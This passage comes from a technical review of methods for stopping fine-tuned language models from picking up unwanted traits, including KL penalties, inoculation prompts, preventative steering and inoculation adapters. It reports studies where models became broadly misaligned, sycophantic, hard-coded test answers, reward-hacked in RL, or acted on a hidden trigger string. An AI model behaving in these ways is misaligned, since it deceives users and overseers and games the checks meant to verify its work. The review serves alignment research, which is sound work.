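Some of this advantage comes from the measurement. Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the animal's probability over the whole run, so a penalty that starts in the last epoch can't lower the probability in the first two. They don't know why early penalties work better. One possible explanation is that the first updates in SFT disturb parameters that alignment also depends on, while later updates are more specific to the task, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) suggests. In that paper's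 tests, stronger KL penalties generally reduced the damage that SFT did to alignment in both model families.

### Learning mathematics from French answers

Animal preferences are narrow, so Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested a broader habit, answering in French. They had GPT-4.1 nano solve the mathematics problems in French and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on its solutions. Then they asked the student 100 unrelated questions in English, such as how to make tea, and used a language detector to count the answers in French. Unlike the hidden preferences, this habit is visible in the training data.

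The table gives percentages for several schedules. The French figures are again averages over the whole of training.

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Liminal training | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Penalty in the first epoch only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Constant penalty | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Penalty that rises from zero | 4.3 | 41.2 |
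| Penalty in the last epoch only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

Liminal training retained about three quarters of the gain in accuracy and kept French at its original level, which partly reflects errors by the language detector. Dropping the penalty after the first epoch retained about nine tenths of the gain but allowed slightly more French. The rising penalty also suppressed French completely, so the main drawback of penalising late in this test was a loss of skill.

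The selectivity may arise because the reference predicts each token from the French text so far, and a multilingual model will usually continue French text in French. Its predictions about language therefore differ from the teacher's mainly at the few points where a response could begin in English or switch to it. A penalty would be large at those points and small at the many tokens that express the mathematics. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they tried only one student and one language.

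### Where liminal training falls short

Llama gained 7.3 points less accuracy with liminal training than with ordinary SFT, and 16 points less when its teacher loved cats. Filtering had left Llama with only 77 to 269 solutions per animal, so the first epoch, which had the full penalty, ended after a few updates. But Gemma had similarly small datasets for five of its eight animals and lost no accuracy on them, so dataset size alone doesn't explain Llama's smaller gain.

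The more serious gap concerns harmful dispositions. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not test the defence against misalignment because they could not reliably pass misalignment from teacher to student in these models. Liu and colleagues did produce malicious Qwen students from number sequences. A constant KL penalty strong enough to cut malicious answers from about 30% to 10% also lowered task accuracy by almost nine points, whereas penalising only the trait direction did not lower it. It isn't known whether a decaying schedule would have avoided the loss.

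### Penalties that strengthen the trait

Limiting how much a student changes can also strengthen subliminal learning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats. With 10,000 examples, a student with a rank-256 LoRA adapter barely acquired the preference. With an added penalty on the size of the adapter's weights, the rank-256 student named the cat about as often as a rank-8 student, or more often.

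Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of restricting the student. With about 26,000 examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat in 87% of answers, while one with full fine-tuning did so in 3%. Earlier work had found that transfer peaks at intermediate ranks, but they showed that this came from using one learning rate for every rank. Lower ranks need larger rates, and with the rate tuned for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Subliminal learning is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, although it appears with far less data at low ranks.

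Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions. A penalty on the weights is larger for memorising the numbers one by one than for learning the compact shift that produced them.

This doesn't directly contradict the results for liminal training. Feng and colleagues added penalties to SFT that act on the student's weights, while a KL penalty acts on its output probabilities. The compact shift is small in the weights, but it changes the probabilities of numbers throughout the data, and a KL penalty counts all of those changes.

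One experiment by Feng and colleagues is harder to reconcile with liminal training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. A higher value of its parameter $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. They selected pairs that an owl-loving prompt made more likely. At $\beta = 0.02$ the students hardly acquired the owl preference, and raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. DPO has no separate penalty term, and $\beta$ also scales the comparison between the two responses, so the experiment isn't equivalent to adding a KL penalty to SFT. It still shows that a model can acquire a hidden preference while staying close to the reference.

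### Emergent misalignment and blocked tasks

Kaczér and colleagues studied the problem from the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The company doesn't know whether a customer's data is harmful, so its defence has to run on every job and must not stop ordinary customers from teaching the model something new. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security, and compared several defences:

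- **KL penalty.** They penalised divergence from the original model on the customer's data, with $\lambda = 0.1$.
- **Distance between activations.** They penalised the squared distance between the student's internal activations and the original model's on the same data, at every fifth layer.
- **Random safe examples.** They mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, equal to 5% of the customer's data.
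- **Selected safe examples.** They mixed in the same amount, but chose conversations that misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did, and left out refusals.

Kaczér and colleagues used two more tasks to test whether the defences also block harmless learning. In one, the model simplified arithmetic expressions in which some operators had swapped meanings. For example, if plus and times are swapped, 4 + 2 is 8. In the other, it answered questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the last two show accuracy.

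| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Plus and times swapped | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Activation distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Random safe examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

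The third column shows how well the model learned the narrow lesson in its data, which here is a bad one. The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment but also removed nearly half of the narrow lesson. Adjusting the penalty's strength did not fully solve this tradeoff. On the medical data, $\lambda = 0.03$ preserved all of the narrow lesson but left 10% of general answers misaligned, while $\lambda = 0.3$ eliminated the general misalignment along with most of the narrow lesson.

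With the penalty, the student scored no better than an untrained model on arithmetic with swapped operators, but the penalty did no harm when the operators kept their normal meanings. The averaging formula doesn't predict this failure, because with $\lambda = 0.1$ the best student would move 91% of the way to its data. The student made only one pass through the data and may not have come close to that optimum. The order of the divergence could also matter, since putting the student first heavily penalises other answers where the original model is almost certain, as it is that 4 + 2 is 6.

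The student learned the Faroese task despite the KL penalty, even though the untrained model answered none of the questions correctly. The answers are short extracts from the passages, so the task is probably unfamiliar to the model but doesn't contradict anything it is confident about. If so, a KL penalty is most likely to block a skill that requires the student to reverse an existing habit. Correcting a model's mistakes often requires this, though many useful skills don't.

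The activation penalty had almost no effect on anything, and increasing its weight a hundredfold made no clear difference. The penalty probably never constrained the student enough for a fair test.

Mixing in safe examples worked without blocking either task. This method has no explicit penalty, but it also trains the student to keep behaving normally outside the customer's subject. For the 7-billion-parameter model, selected examples did best overall. For the 32-billion-parameter model, adding selected examples equal to 5% of the customer's data left 4.5% of general answers misaligned, compared with 2.8% for the KL penalty and 30.3% with no defence. Raising the proportion to 50% cut misaligned answers to 0.3%. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, so small differences mean little.

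In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. The model reached 88% with a KL penalty weighted at 0.1, but only 61% with a weight of 1. Mixing in safe examples did not reduce accuracy.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty. Liminal training deliberately ends with almost no penalty. This seems to work for animal preferences and French, but a student that learns from harmful examples may become misaligned as soon as the penalty fades.

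### A reference that moves

If a fixed reference prevents the student from learning, the developer can update the reference during training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with a technique borrowed from reinforcement learning. For each token in the data, the method compares the student's current probability with that of a recent copy of the student. Once the student makes the token more than 1.28 times as likely as the copy does, the token stops contributing to the update. After a few steps, the current student replaces the copy.

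Qwen2.5-7B was trained on long solutions to mathematics problems, then tested on AIME 2024, a hard competition, and on a test of following instructions. All scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 22.1 | 54.4 |
| SFT with a KL penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 19.3 | 55.4 |
| Clipped updates, fixed copy | 13.0 | 76.5 |
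| Clipped updates, new copy every 4 steps | 22.5 | 72.1 |

With a fixed copy, the student kept its ability to follow instructions but learned little mathematics. When the copy moved, the student learned as much mathematics as with ordinary SFT and lost little of its other abilities. The ordinary KL penalty somewhat reduced how much mathematics the student learned and barely protected instruction-following. Zhu and colleagues computed this penalty on the mathematics data, so it directly constrained the student only on mathematics problems.

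A moving reference may not block dispositions. The copy includes whatever the student has already picked up, so the student could move a long way toward its teacher in small steps without the method stopping any of them. Zhu and colleagues measured general abilities and truthfulness, but did not use a teacher with an unwanted trait.

### Computing the penalty on other data

A penalty on the training responses can't directly protect the student's behaviour on other subjects. In July 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tried computing it on separate alignment data, meaning examples of the good behaviour the developer wants to preserve. The objective becomes

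$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\text{task data}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, p_0)\ \text{on alignment data}$$

The averaging formula no longer applies, because no token has both an imitation loss and a penalty. In principle, the student could match the teacher perfectly on the task and the reference model perfectly on everything else. But it uses the same parameters for both, so matching one more closely may still make it match the other less closely.

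Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods in two settings. In both, the alignment data was less than a quarter the size of the task data. In the first setting, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. The alignment data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

In the second setting, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and the assistant confirmed it. The proposed answer was always correct, so the data contained neither sycophancy nor disagreement. The model became better at mathematics, including problems outside the training data, but it also began to confirm false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even when it could give the right answer. The alignment data for this setting showed an assistant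 correcting users who named the wrong capital city.

The methods, and how they did, were as follows:

- **Training on both kinds of data.** This did not prevent misalignment in the medical setting and even increased it slightly. Giving the alignment data more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task.
- **KL penalty on the alignment data.** Together with DPO, this gave the best trade-off in the medical setting. It was also promising against sycophancy.
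- **DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.** This performed about as well as the KL penalty in the medical setting.
- **Penalising changes in activations on the alignment data.** This was promising against sycophancy.
- **Gradient projection.** This removes from each task update the part that lies along the gradient for the alignment data. It gave the best result against sycophancy.
- **Safe LoRA.** This projects the finished adapter onto a direction computed from the difference between a model's weights before and after its original alignment training. It did poorly in both settings.
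- **O-LoRA.** This trains separate adapters for the task and the alignment data and pushes them toward unrelated directions. It did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots.

The sycophancy results varied widely between runs, even with six random seeds per method, so gradient projection's lead is uncertain. The medical results were more consistent, and Azarbal and colleagues note that separate work on the same data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing in alignment data.

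The contrast between training on the alignment data and using it for a KL penalty is informative because both methods saw the same examples. Another model had written the answers, and some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Training on the answers teaches the student to imitate them. The KL penalty uses them only to compare the student with its earlier self, so their quality matters less. Azarbal and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they did not test it by repeating the comparison with answers written by the original model.

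A plausible explanation for Safe LoRA's failure against sycophancy is that the original alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, also makes the model more agreeable. Keeping an update in line with that training would then do nothing to prevent sycophancy.

The choice of alignment data limits all of these methods. In the sycophancy setting, examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, but examples from more distant subjects did not. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy experiment. They taught a model to assign colours to points by a rule that covered several categories of trigger word, such as animals and foods. Then they reversed the rule for words like "happy", and the model forgot the original rule for every other category. Adding examples with one food word restored the rule for that word but did little for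 other foods. With five words, the benefit began to spread to other categories, though the rule recovered slowly for negative emotion words.

These toy results come from mixing in extra examples, so a KL penalty on the same data might generalise better. But a developer would still have to choose prompts close enough to the situations where the disposition would appear. In both of Azarbal and colleagues' main settings, a careful reader of the training data could have guessed what might go wrong. A developer whose teacher passes on a preference through clean-looking numbers would have no clue from the data about where to apply the penalty.

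## Supplying the disposition during training so that it is not learned

A penalty works against the training data, which pulls the student toward the teacher. Inoculation is meant to weaken the pull toward the unwanted disposition instead. The developer makes the student show that disposition throughout training, using something that is easy to remove later, such as a prompt that tells the student to be malicious. Because the prompt already makes the student malicious, the student can match the malice in the data with less change to its weights. The developer removes the prompt after training, and if the method has worked, the student keeps the skill without the malice.

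### The gradient at one token

A language model gives each possible token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the next token in the training data is $v^*$, the loss is $-\log q(v^*)$. Its derivative with respect to that token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{v^*}} = q(v^*) - 1$$

Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the logit up with a strength of $1 - q(v^*)$. If the token belongs to malicious advice and the student assigns it a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If a prompt raises that probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.10.

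Now suppose another token is the correct next step of a proof, and the student gives it a probability of 20% with or without the prompt. The push on that token stays at 0.80, because the prompt has not made it more likely. Inoculation can therefore be selective, provided that the prompt makes the trait more likely without changing the probability of the skill. A KL penalty on the teacher's responses, by contrast, dilutes both skills and traits.

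The student trains with the prompt but has to work without it, so it also matters how much of the training carries over. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed inoculation at the same time as Tan and colleagues, and their paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They describe the whole training run with a simple model. Let $T_0$ be the level of a trait in the untrained student, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ its level when the untrained student gets the inoculation prompt, and $T_{\text{data}}$ its level in the training data. After training, the level without the prompt is

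$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

The difference in brackets is what the student still has to learn with the prompt in place, and $k$ is the fraction that carries over to ordinary use. Suppose a trait starts at 20 on a scale of 100, is at 80 in the training data, and $k = 1$. Training without the prompt raises the trait to 80. If the prompt already raises the trait to 70, training with it leaves the student at only 30 in ordinary use. If the prompt raises it to 90, the student ends at 10, below where it started.

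The same formula applies to the desired trait, so a prompt that also elicits that trait makes the model learn less of it. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brief ones. The model became almost as playful as after ordinary training and learned almost none of the brevity. But when the responses were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playful ones also stopped the model from learning empathy. The prompt had already made the untrained model's answers more empathetic, so there was less empathy left to learn. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how much the prompt changes the desired trait. Across 32 combinations of data, prompt and measured trait, $k$ was close to 1, falling slightly for large changes.

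### Inoculation prompts

In a simple test of the method, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, using the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the prompt and asked everyday questions, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and never in capitals. The prompt had therefore separated two traits that always appeared together in the training data.

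Inoculation did not always separate the two traits fully. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well, and Tan and colleagues could not identify why. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model inoculated against Spanish gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the test prompt told it to be a helpful assistant and be concise, but 35% of the time without the request to be concise. Inoculating against capitals worked much better, giving ordinary Spanish in at least 96% of answers under either prompt.

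A developer can also inoculate only part of a dataset. When half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half made the model answer in French. This helps if the developer can tell which of a teacher's responses show the trait but wants to keep those responses for the skill they teach.

To study emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets: the insecure code from the original experiment, examples of cheating on tasks, and a new set of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment in every case. The effect was similar in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

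Without the prompt, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, cheated on simple tasks like those in the data, and expressed odd tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that these narrower habits remained because the prompt supplied only general malice. If the narrow habit were a useful skill, a developer would want it to remain. The result also helps explain why Betley and colleagues' model did not become misaligned when users asked for insecure code for a class. The request may have acted as an inoculation prompt by giving the model an innocent reason to write such code.

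The wording of the prompt matters. A prompt that described a model that writes code, but didn't mention errors, gave no protection. "You are evil" worked noticeably worse than "You are malicious". But the developer doesn't need to know every detail of the unwanted behaviour. In one test, a model learned to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular string. A prompt that described the assistant as evil whenever an "unusual token" appeared greatly weakened the trigger's effect, even though it didn't name the string.

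### Inoculating against hidden preferences

If the teacher in the owl experiments is the student's own base model with an owl prompt, and the student trains with the same prompt, their distributions start out identical. The KL divergence between them and the average gradient are then both zero. The theory therefore predicts that, apart from random variation and the effects of filtering, the student has nothing to learn from the data. That includes skills, because the teacher can't do anything that the prompted student can't.

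Tan and colleagues tested this with about 30,000 number sequences from an owl-loving GPT-4.1. Ordinary training raised how often the student named the owl from about 10% to 25%. Training with a prompt about loving owls, or with a short paraphrase of that prompt, prevented the increase.

More surprisingly, a prompt about hating owls also worked, while a prompt about loving birds didn't. Tan and colleagues, who describe these results as preliminary, suggest that the student mainly learns to give the word "owl" more prominence, which a prompt can do whether it praises owls or insults them. This agrees with the token-entanglement account, although other evidence counts against that account as a general explanation. The failure of the bird prompt is more troubling for a developer, because it suggests that an approximate guess about a hidden preference may not be enough.

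### Choosing a prompt

If inoculation works by supplying the trait, prompts that elicit the trait more strongly should protect better against learning it. Wichers and colleagues tested this on four kinds of flawed data: hard-coded solutions to programming problems, restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating, mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, and hostile replies to Reddit posts. For each prompt, they measured how strongly it elicited the bad behaviour before training and how well training with it prevented that behaviour. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the hostile replies, and 0.57 for both the mathematics conversations and the programming problems.

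A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between prompts. For sycophancy, the test was more useful for rejecting bad prompts than for finding good ones. Every prompt that elicited no extra sycophancy failed, but so did some that elicited a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers.

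One programming result doesn't fit the theory well. Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen 2 base model entirely on hard-coded solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct solutions than before training, although none of these prompts had made the untrained model hard-code its answers. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, did much worse, so the content of the prompts must have mattered. The base model is poor at following instructions, so it may have had to learn to follow the inoculation prompt before the prompt could supply the behaviour.

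Training for longer can weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary tests on programming and the Reddit replies, and suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original interpretation of the prompt. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

Wichers and colleagues found that using an inoculation prompt on clean data caused no significant loss of task performance in any of the four settings, though a model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. Because the harm was small, a developer who only suspects that a teacher is sycophantic can inoculate against sycophancy without first proving it.

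### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training became broadly misaligned. Ordinary training on human feedback only partly solved the problem. The Decoder reports that the model then seemed aligned in chat but remained misaligned when programming.

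Anthropic then told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. According to Riché and colleagues, this reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90%. As with insecure code, inoculation mostly prevented the broad disposition but not the narrow habit. The model still learned to hack, so a developer would still have to fix the flawed scoring to get honest solutions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so a prompt that permits cheating can lead it to cheat more often, which leaves more cheating for training to reward. In a variant called recontextualisation, the model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them under an inoculation prompt that encourages it. This keeps the inoculation prompt from affecting what the model writes in the first step.

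Anthropic has since used inoculation in released models. Africa and Holmes cite two of its 2026 risk reports, one describing inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and the other describing it as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking itself. If that result is typical, it makes sense to use inoculation as a backup to other defences.

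### Preventative steering

A developer can also supply the trait through the model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced this method, called preventative steering. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz et al., 2026) describes the procedure and compares it with prompts.

To find a persona vector for malice, the developer has a model answer questions maliciously and then harmlessly, and discards answers that don't fit. If $\bar{h}_{\text{trait}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$ are the model's average activations at one layer on the two sets of answers, the persona vector is

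$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

During training, the developer adds $\varepsilon v$ to that layer's activations at every token, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The developer stops adding it after training. To steer the finished model away from malice, the developer would instead subtract the same vector.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and had another model score how evil the resulting student was, from 0 to 100. Trained on moderately malicious data, the student scored 34.3 without a defence, 1.3 with steering and 2.0 with inoculation prompts. On more extreme data, the scores were 91.7, 33.3 and 31.6. Steering with a random vector of the same size or using neutral prompts had almost no effect.

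They then rewrote the extreme answers in capital letters, to see whether the student could learn the capitals without the malice. The table shows the malice score and the percentage of capitals.

| Training | Malice | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4 |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8 |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8 |

Grant and colleagues chose the strengths so that the figures for capitals would be similar, making the comparison fair. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the malice, but they blocked the capitals too. This happened partly because the training loss covered the prompts as well as the answers, which they found makes inoculation prompts suppress harmless traits more strongly.

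### When steering increases the error

Inoculation prompts lowered the student's loss on malicious data, as the gradient argument predicts. Steering could raise the loss at strengths that protected against learning the disposition, so this protection can't always come from leaving the student less error to learn from.

The explanation may be that steering overshoots. Let $\mathcal{L}(\varepsilon)$ be the loss when the developer adds $\varepsilon v$ to the activations $h$. Its slope is

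$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = v \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

While the slope of the loss is negative, adding more malice would fit the data better, so training pushes the activations further toward malice. This push disappears at the minimum. Beyond the minimum, the steered student is more malicious than the data, so training pushes the activations away from malice. The loss may be higher there than without steering, but the student learns to be less malicious.

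Grant and colleagues measured this push along the malice vector. It pointed toward malice without a defence, was close to zero with inoculation prompts, and pointed away from malice with steering. As expected, the student acquired more malice when they forced the push toward malice and less when they forced it away. Removing the push entirely weakened the protection that steering gave but not the protection that prompts gave, so prompts must also work in some other way.

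The reversal gives steering an advantage when the student already has some of the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues took a student already trained on the extreme data and trained it on that data again. Compared with using no defence, steering lowered its final malice score by 61 points, while rotating among three inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt helped somewhat more, reducing a moderately malicious student's score from 34.3 to about 25 on average, but steering reduced it to 2.1.

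### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation adapter supplies the trait through added weights. Riché and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, introduced the method in June 2026. It has four steps:

1. **Train.** Train a LoRA adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. **Freeze.** Fix the adapter's weights so that they can't change.
3. **Attach.** Add it to the student, together with a new adapter for the task, and train only the task adapter on the teacher's data.
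4. **Discard.** Remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the student with the task adapter alone.

During training, each adapted weight matrix is $W_0 + \Delta_{\text{trait}} + \Delta_{\text{task}}$, and only $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ can change. The developer then removes the inoculation adapter, $\Delta_{\text{trait}}$, and deploys $W_0 + \Delta_{\text{task}}$. Riché and colleagues found that attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the initial loss on the task data in most of their tests, which is consistent with the gradient argument. They also suggest that whatever the task adapter still learns about the trait builds on the inoculation adapter, and so stops working when that adapter is removed.

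The trait data doesn't have to resemble the teacher's. Adapters trained on unrelated questions worked about as well as those trained on the task's own questions, so a developer could train one adapter for malice and reuse it. But the adapter has to carry the right trait. An adapter for a different trait gave much less protection than the matching one, and a random adapter of the same size gave none.

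The basic adapter applies the trait at full strength to every token, including those where it has nothing to explain. In the gated version, small trainable gates decide how strongly it acts. For an activation $x$, the gates and the adapter's contribution are

$$g(x) = \sigma(W_g x + b_g), \qquad B_{\text{trait}}\big(g(x) \odot A_{\text{trait}}\,x\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so there is one gate for each of the adapter's ranks. The gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so they can settle before the task adapter learns the trait.

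The complementary version also gates the task adapter, in the opposite direction:

$$B_{\text{trait}}\big(g(x) \odot A_{\text{trait}}\,x\big) + B_{\text{task}}\big((1-g(x)) \odot A_{\text{task}}\,x\big)$$

The gate can open where the trait explains the data, reducing the task adapter's contribution, and close elsewhere so that the task adapter fits the data. The developer discards the gates at the end, so the task adapter then acts at full strength everywhere. If a gate had stayed half open, discarding it would double the task adapter's contribution. This may partly explain why this version retains more of the desired trait but also learns more of the unwanted trait.

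### The nine-setup comparison

Riché and colleagues compared the three adapters with inoculation prompts, preventative steering, a KL penalty and concept ablation, which blocks the trait's internal direction during training. They used nine setups and, by their count, five model families. In every setup, the training data showed a desired and an unwanted trait together.

| Model | Desired trait | Unwanted trait |
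|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating its confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from reckless sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from reckless sports advice |
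| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B base | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

The fifth setup, with reckless sports advice in French, shows how the method is meant to work. To train the inoculation adapter, Riché and colleagues took 5,000 ordinary conversations on other subjects and had a model rewrite the answers to be extremely misaligned. They then attached this adapter and trained a task adapter on the sports advice. Because the inoculation adapter already made malicious answers likely, but not French ones, the task adapter had much more to learn about French than about malice.

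They then removed the inoculation adapter and asked the students 48 questions on other subjects, ten times each. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and clearly harmful. The basic and gated adapters reduced misalignment more than the best inoculation prompt did, and students trained with them spoke French about as often as those trained with the prompt. The complementary version performed about as well as the prompt.

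To combine the setups, Riché and colleagues put every result on the same scale. If $D$ is the level of the desired trait and $U$ the level of the unwanted one, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{D - D_{\text{untrained}}}{D_{\text{safe}} - D_{\text{untrained}}}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{U - U_{\text{untrained}}}{U_{\text{harmful}} - U_{\text{untrained}}}$$

The subscript "safe" refers to a student trained on data with only the desired trait, and "harmful" to one trained on the mixed data without a defence. Perfect results would be a retention of 1 and a leakage of 0.

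On average, the basic adapter had the least leakage but retained less of the desired trait than prompts or steering did. The gated adapter retained about as much as steering, with less leakage. The complementary version retained about as much as training without a defence, with roughly as much leakage as steering. Concept ablation gave a worse trade-off, and the KL penalty gave the worst.

The confidence intervals are wide, so these averages don't establish how large the adapters' advantage is. Riché and colleagues chose the best of several prompts, steering vectors and penalty strengths in many setups but trained only one inoculation adapter for each setup, which favoured the older methods. However, they included the last three setups because prompts fail to elicit the unwanted trait in them, so the average may exaggerate the adapters' advantage over prompts for a trait that a prompt can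 easily elicit.

### Why the KL penalty came last

A KL penalty had been among the best methods in Azarbal and colleagues' benchmark, but in the benchmark's medical setup the student only had to learn a narrow habit without generalising from it. In Riché and colleagues' setups, the desired trait has to generalise.

In most setups, they computed the penalty on 1,000 ordinary instructions, with answers that showed neither trait. In the French setup, the student should answer such instructions in French, while the reference model would normally answer an English instruction in English. Suppose the student begins with a French word 90% of the time and the reference does so 0.01% of the time. The first word alone then adds about 8 nats to the KL divergence from student to reference, so the penalty discourages French as well as malice.

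Yanagisawa and colleagues benefited from the same effect when they used liminal training to stop a student from answering in French. Whether to use a KL penalty therefore depends on where the developer wants the new behaviour to appear. It may suit a developer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems and otherwise stay the same, but it is a poor choice for teaching a new language or style.

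### Traits that a prompt can't supply

An inoculation prompt works only if the model is able and willing to show the trait. Riché and colleagues tested cases where this condition isn't met in the last three setups. In the cipher setup, the model had to answer in French with every letter shifted along the alphabet, by 7 places for the first letter of a word, 8 for the second, and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The model couldn't apply the rule even when a prompt explained it, so the prompt couldn't supply the cipher during training and didn't stop the model from learning it.

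An adapter can supply the cipher because it can be trained to use the cipher first. With all three adapter versions, the student learned to speak ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although its training data contained only encoded French. Of the nine setups, this one comes closest to separating two skills, and it suggests that inoculation isn't limited to style or character.

In the hate-speech setup, the model refused to follow the inoculation prompt, so the prompt again gave no protection. The adapters protected the model because Riché and colleagues could train hate speech into them directly. The sycophancy setup used a base model that followed instructions unreliably, and only the adapters reduced sycophancy, though not completely. Preventative steering worked well in two of these three setups.

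This makes adapters more widely applicable than prompts, but each trait requires training a deliberately bad component on data that isolates the trait. With the base model, Riché and colleagues first attached a temporary adapter for following instructions. Without it, the inoculation adapter would have learned to follow instructions as well as to be sycophantic, and the student might then have failed to learn to follow instructions.

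### Uneven results across tasks

Africa and Holmes tested inoculation on newer models, with less consistent results. They trained on extreme-sports advice that included historical background, the trait they wanted to keep. The inoculation adapter removed the historical background along with the recklessness. So although levels of French were similar in Riché and colleagues' setup, an adapter may not preserve other desired traits, even when the harmful advice is on the same subject.

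They also tested stratified inoculation, a variant from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that mixes in clean examples, on two of Wichers and colleagues' tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, the models misbehaved when tested without an inoculation prompt.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Ordinary SFT | Stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers | Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | 4.9 |
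| Hard-coding answers | Gemma-4-31B | 98.5 | 5.3 |
| Hard-coding answers | OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1 | 5.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | Qwen3.6-27B | 29.8 | 17.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | OLMo-3.1-32B | 14.9 | 14.7 |

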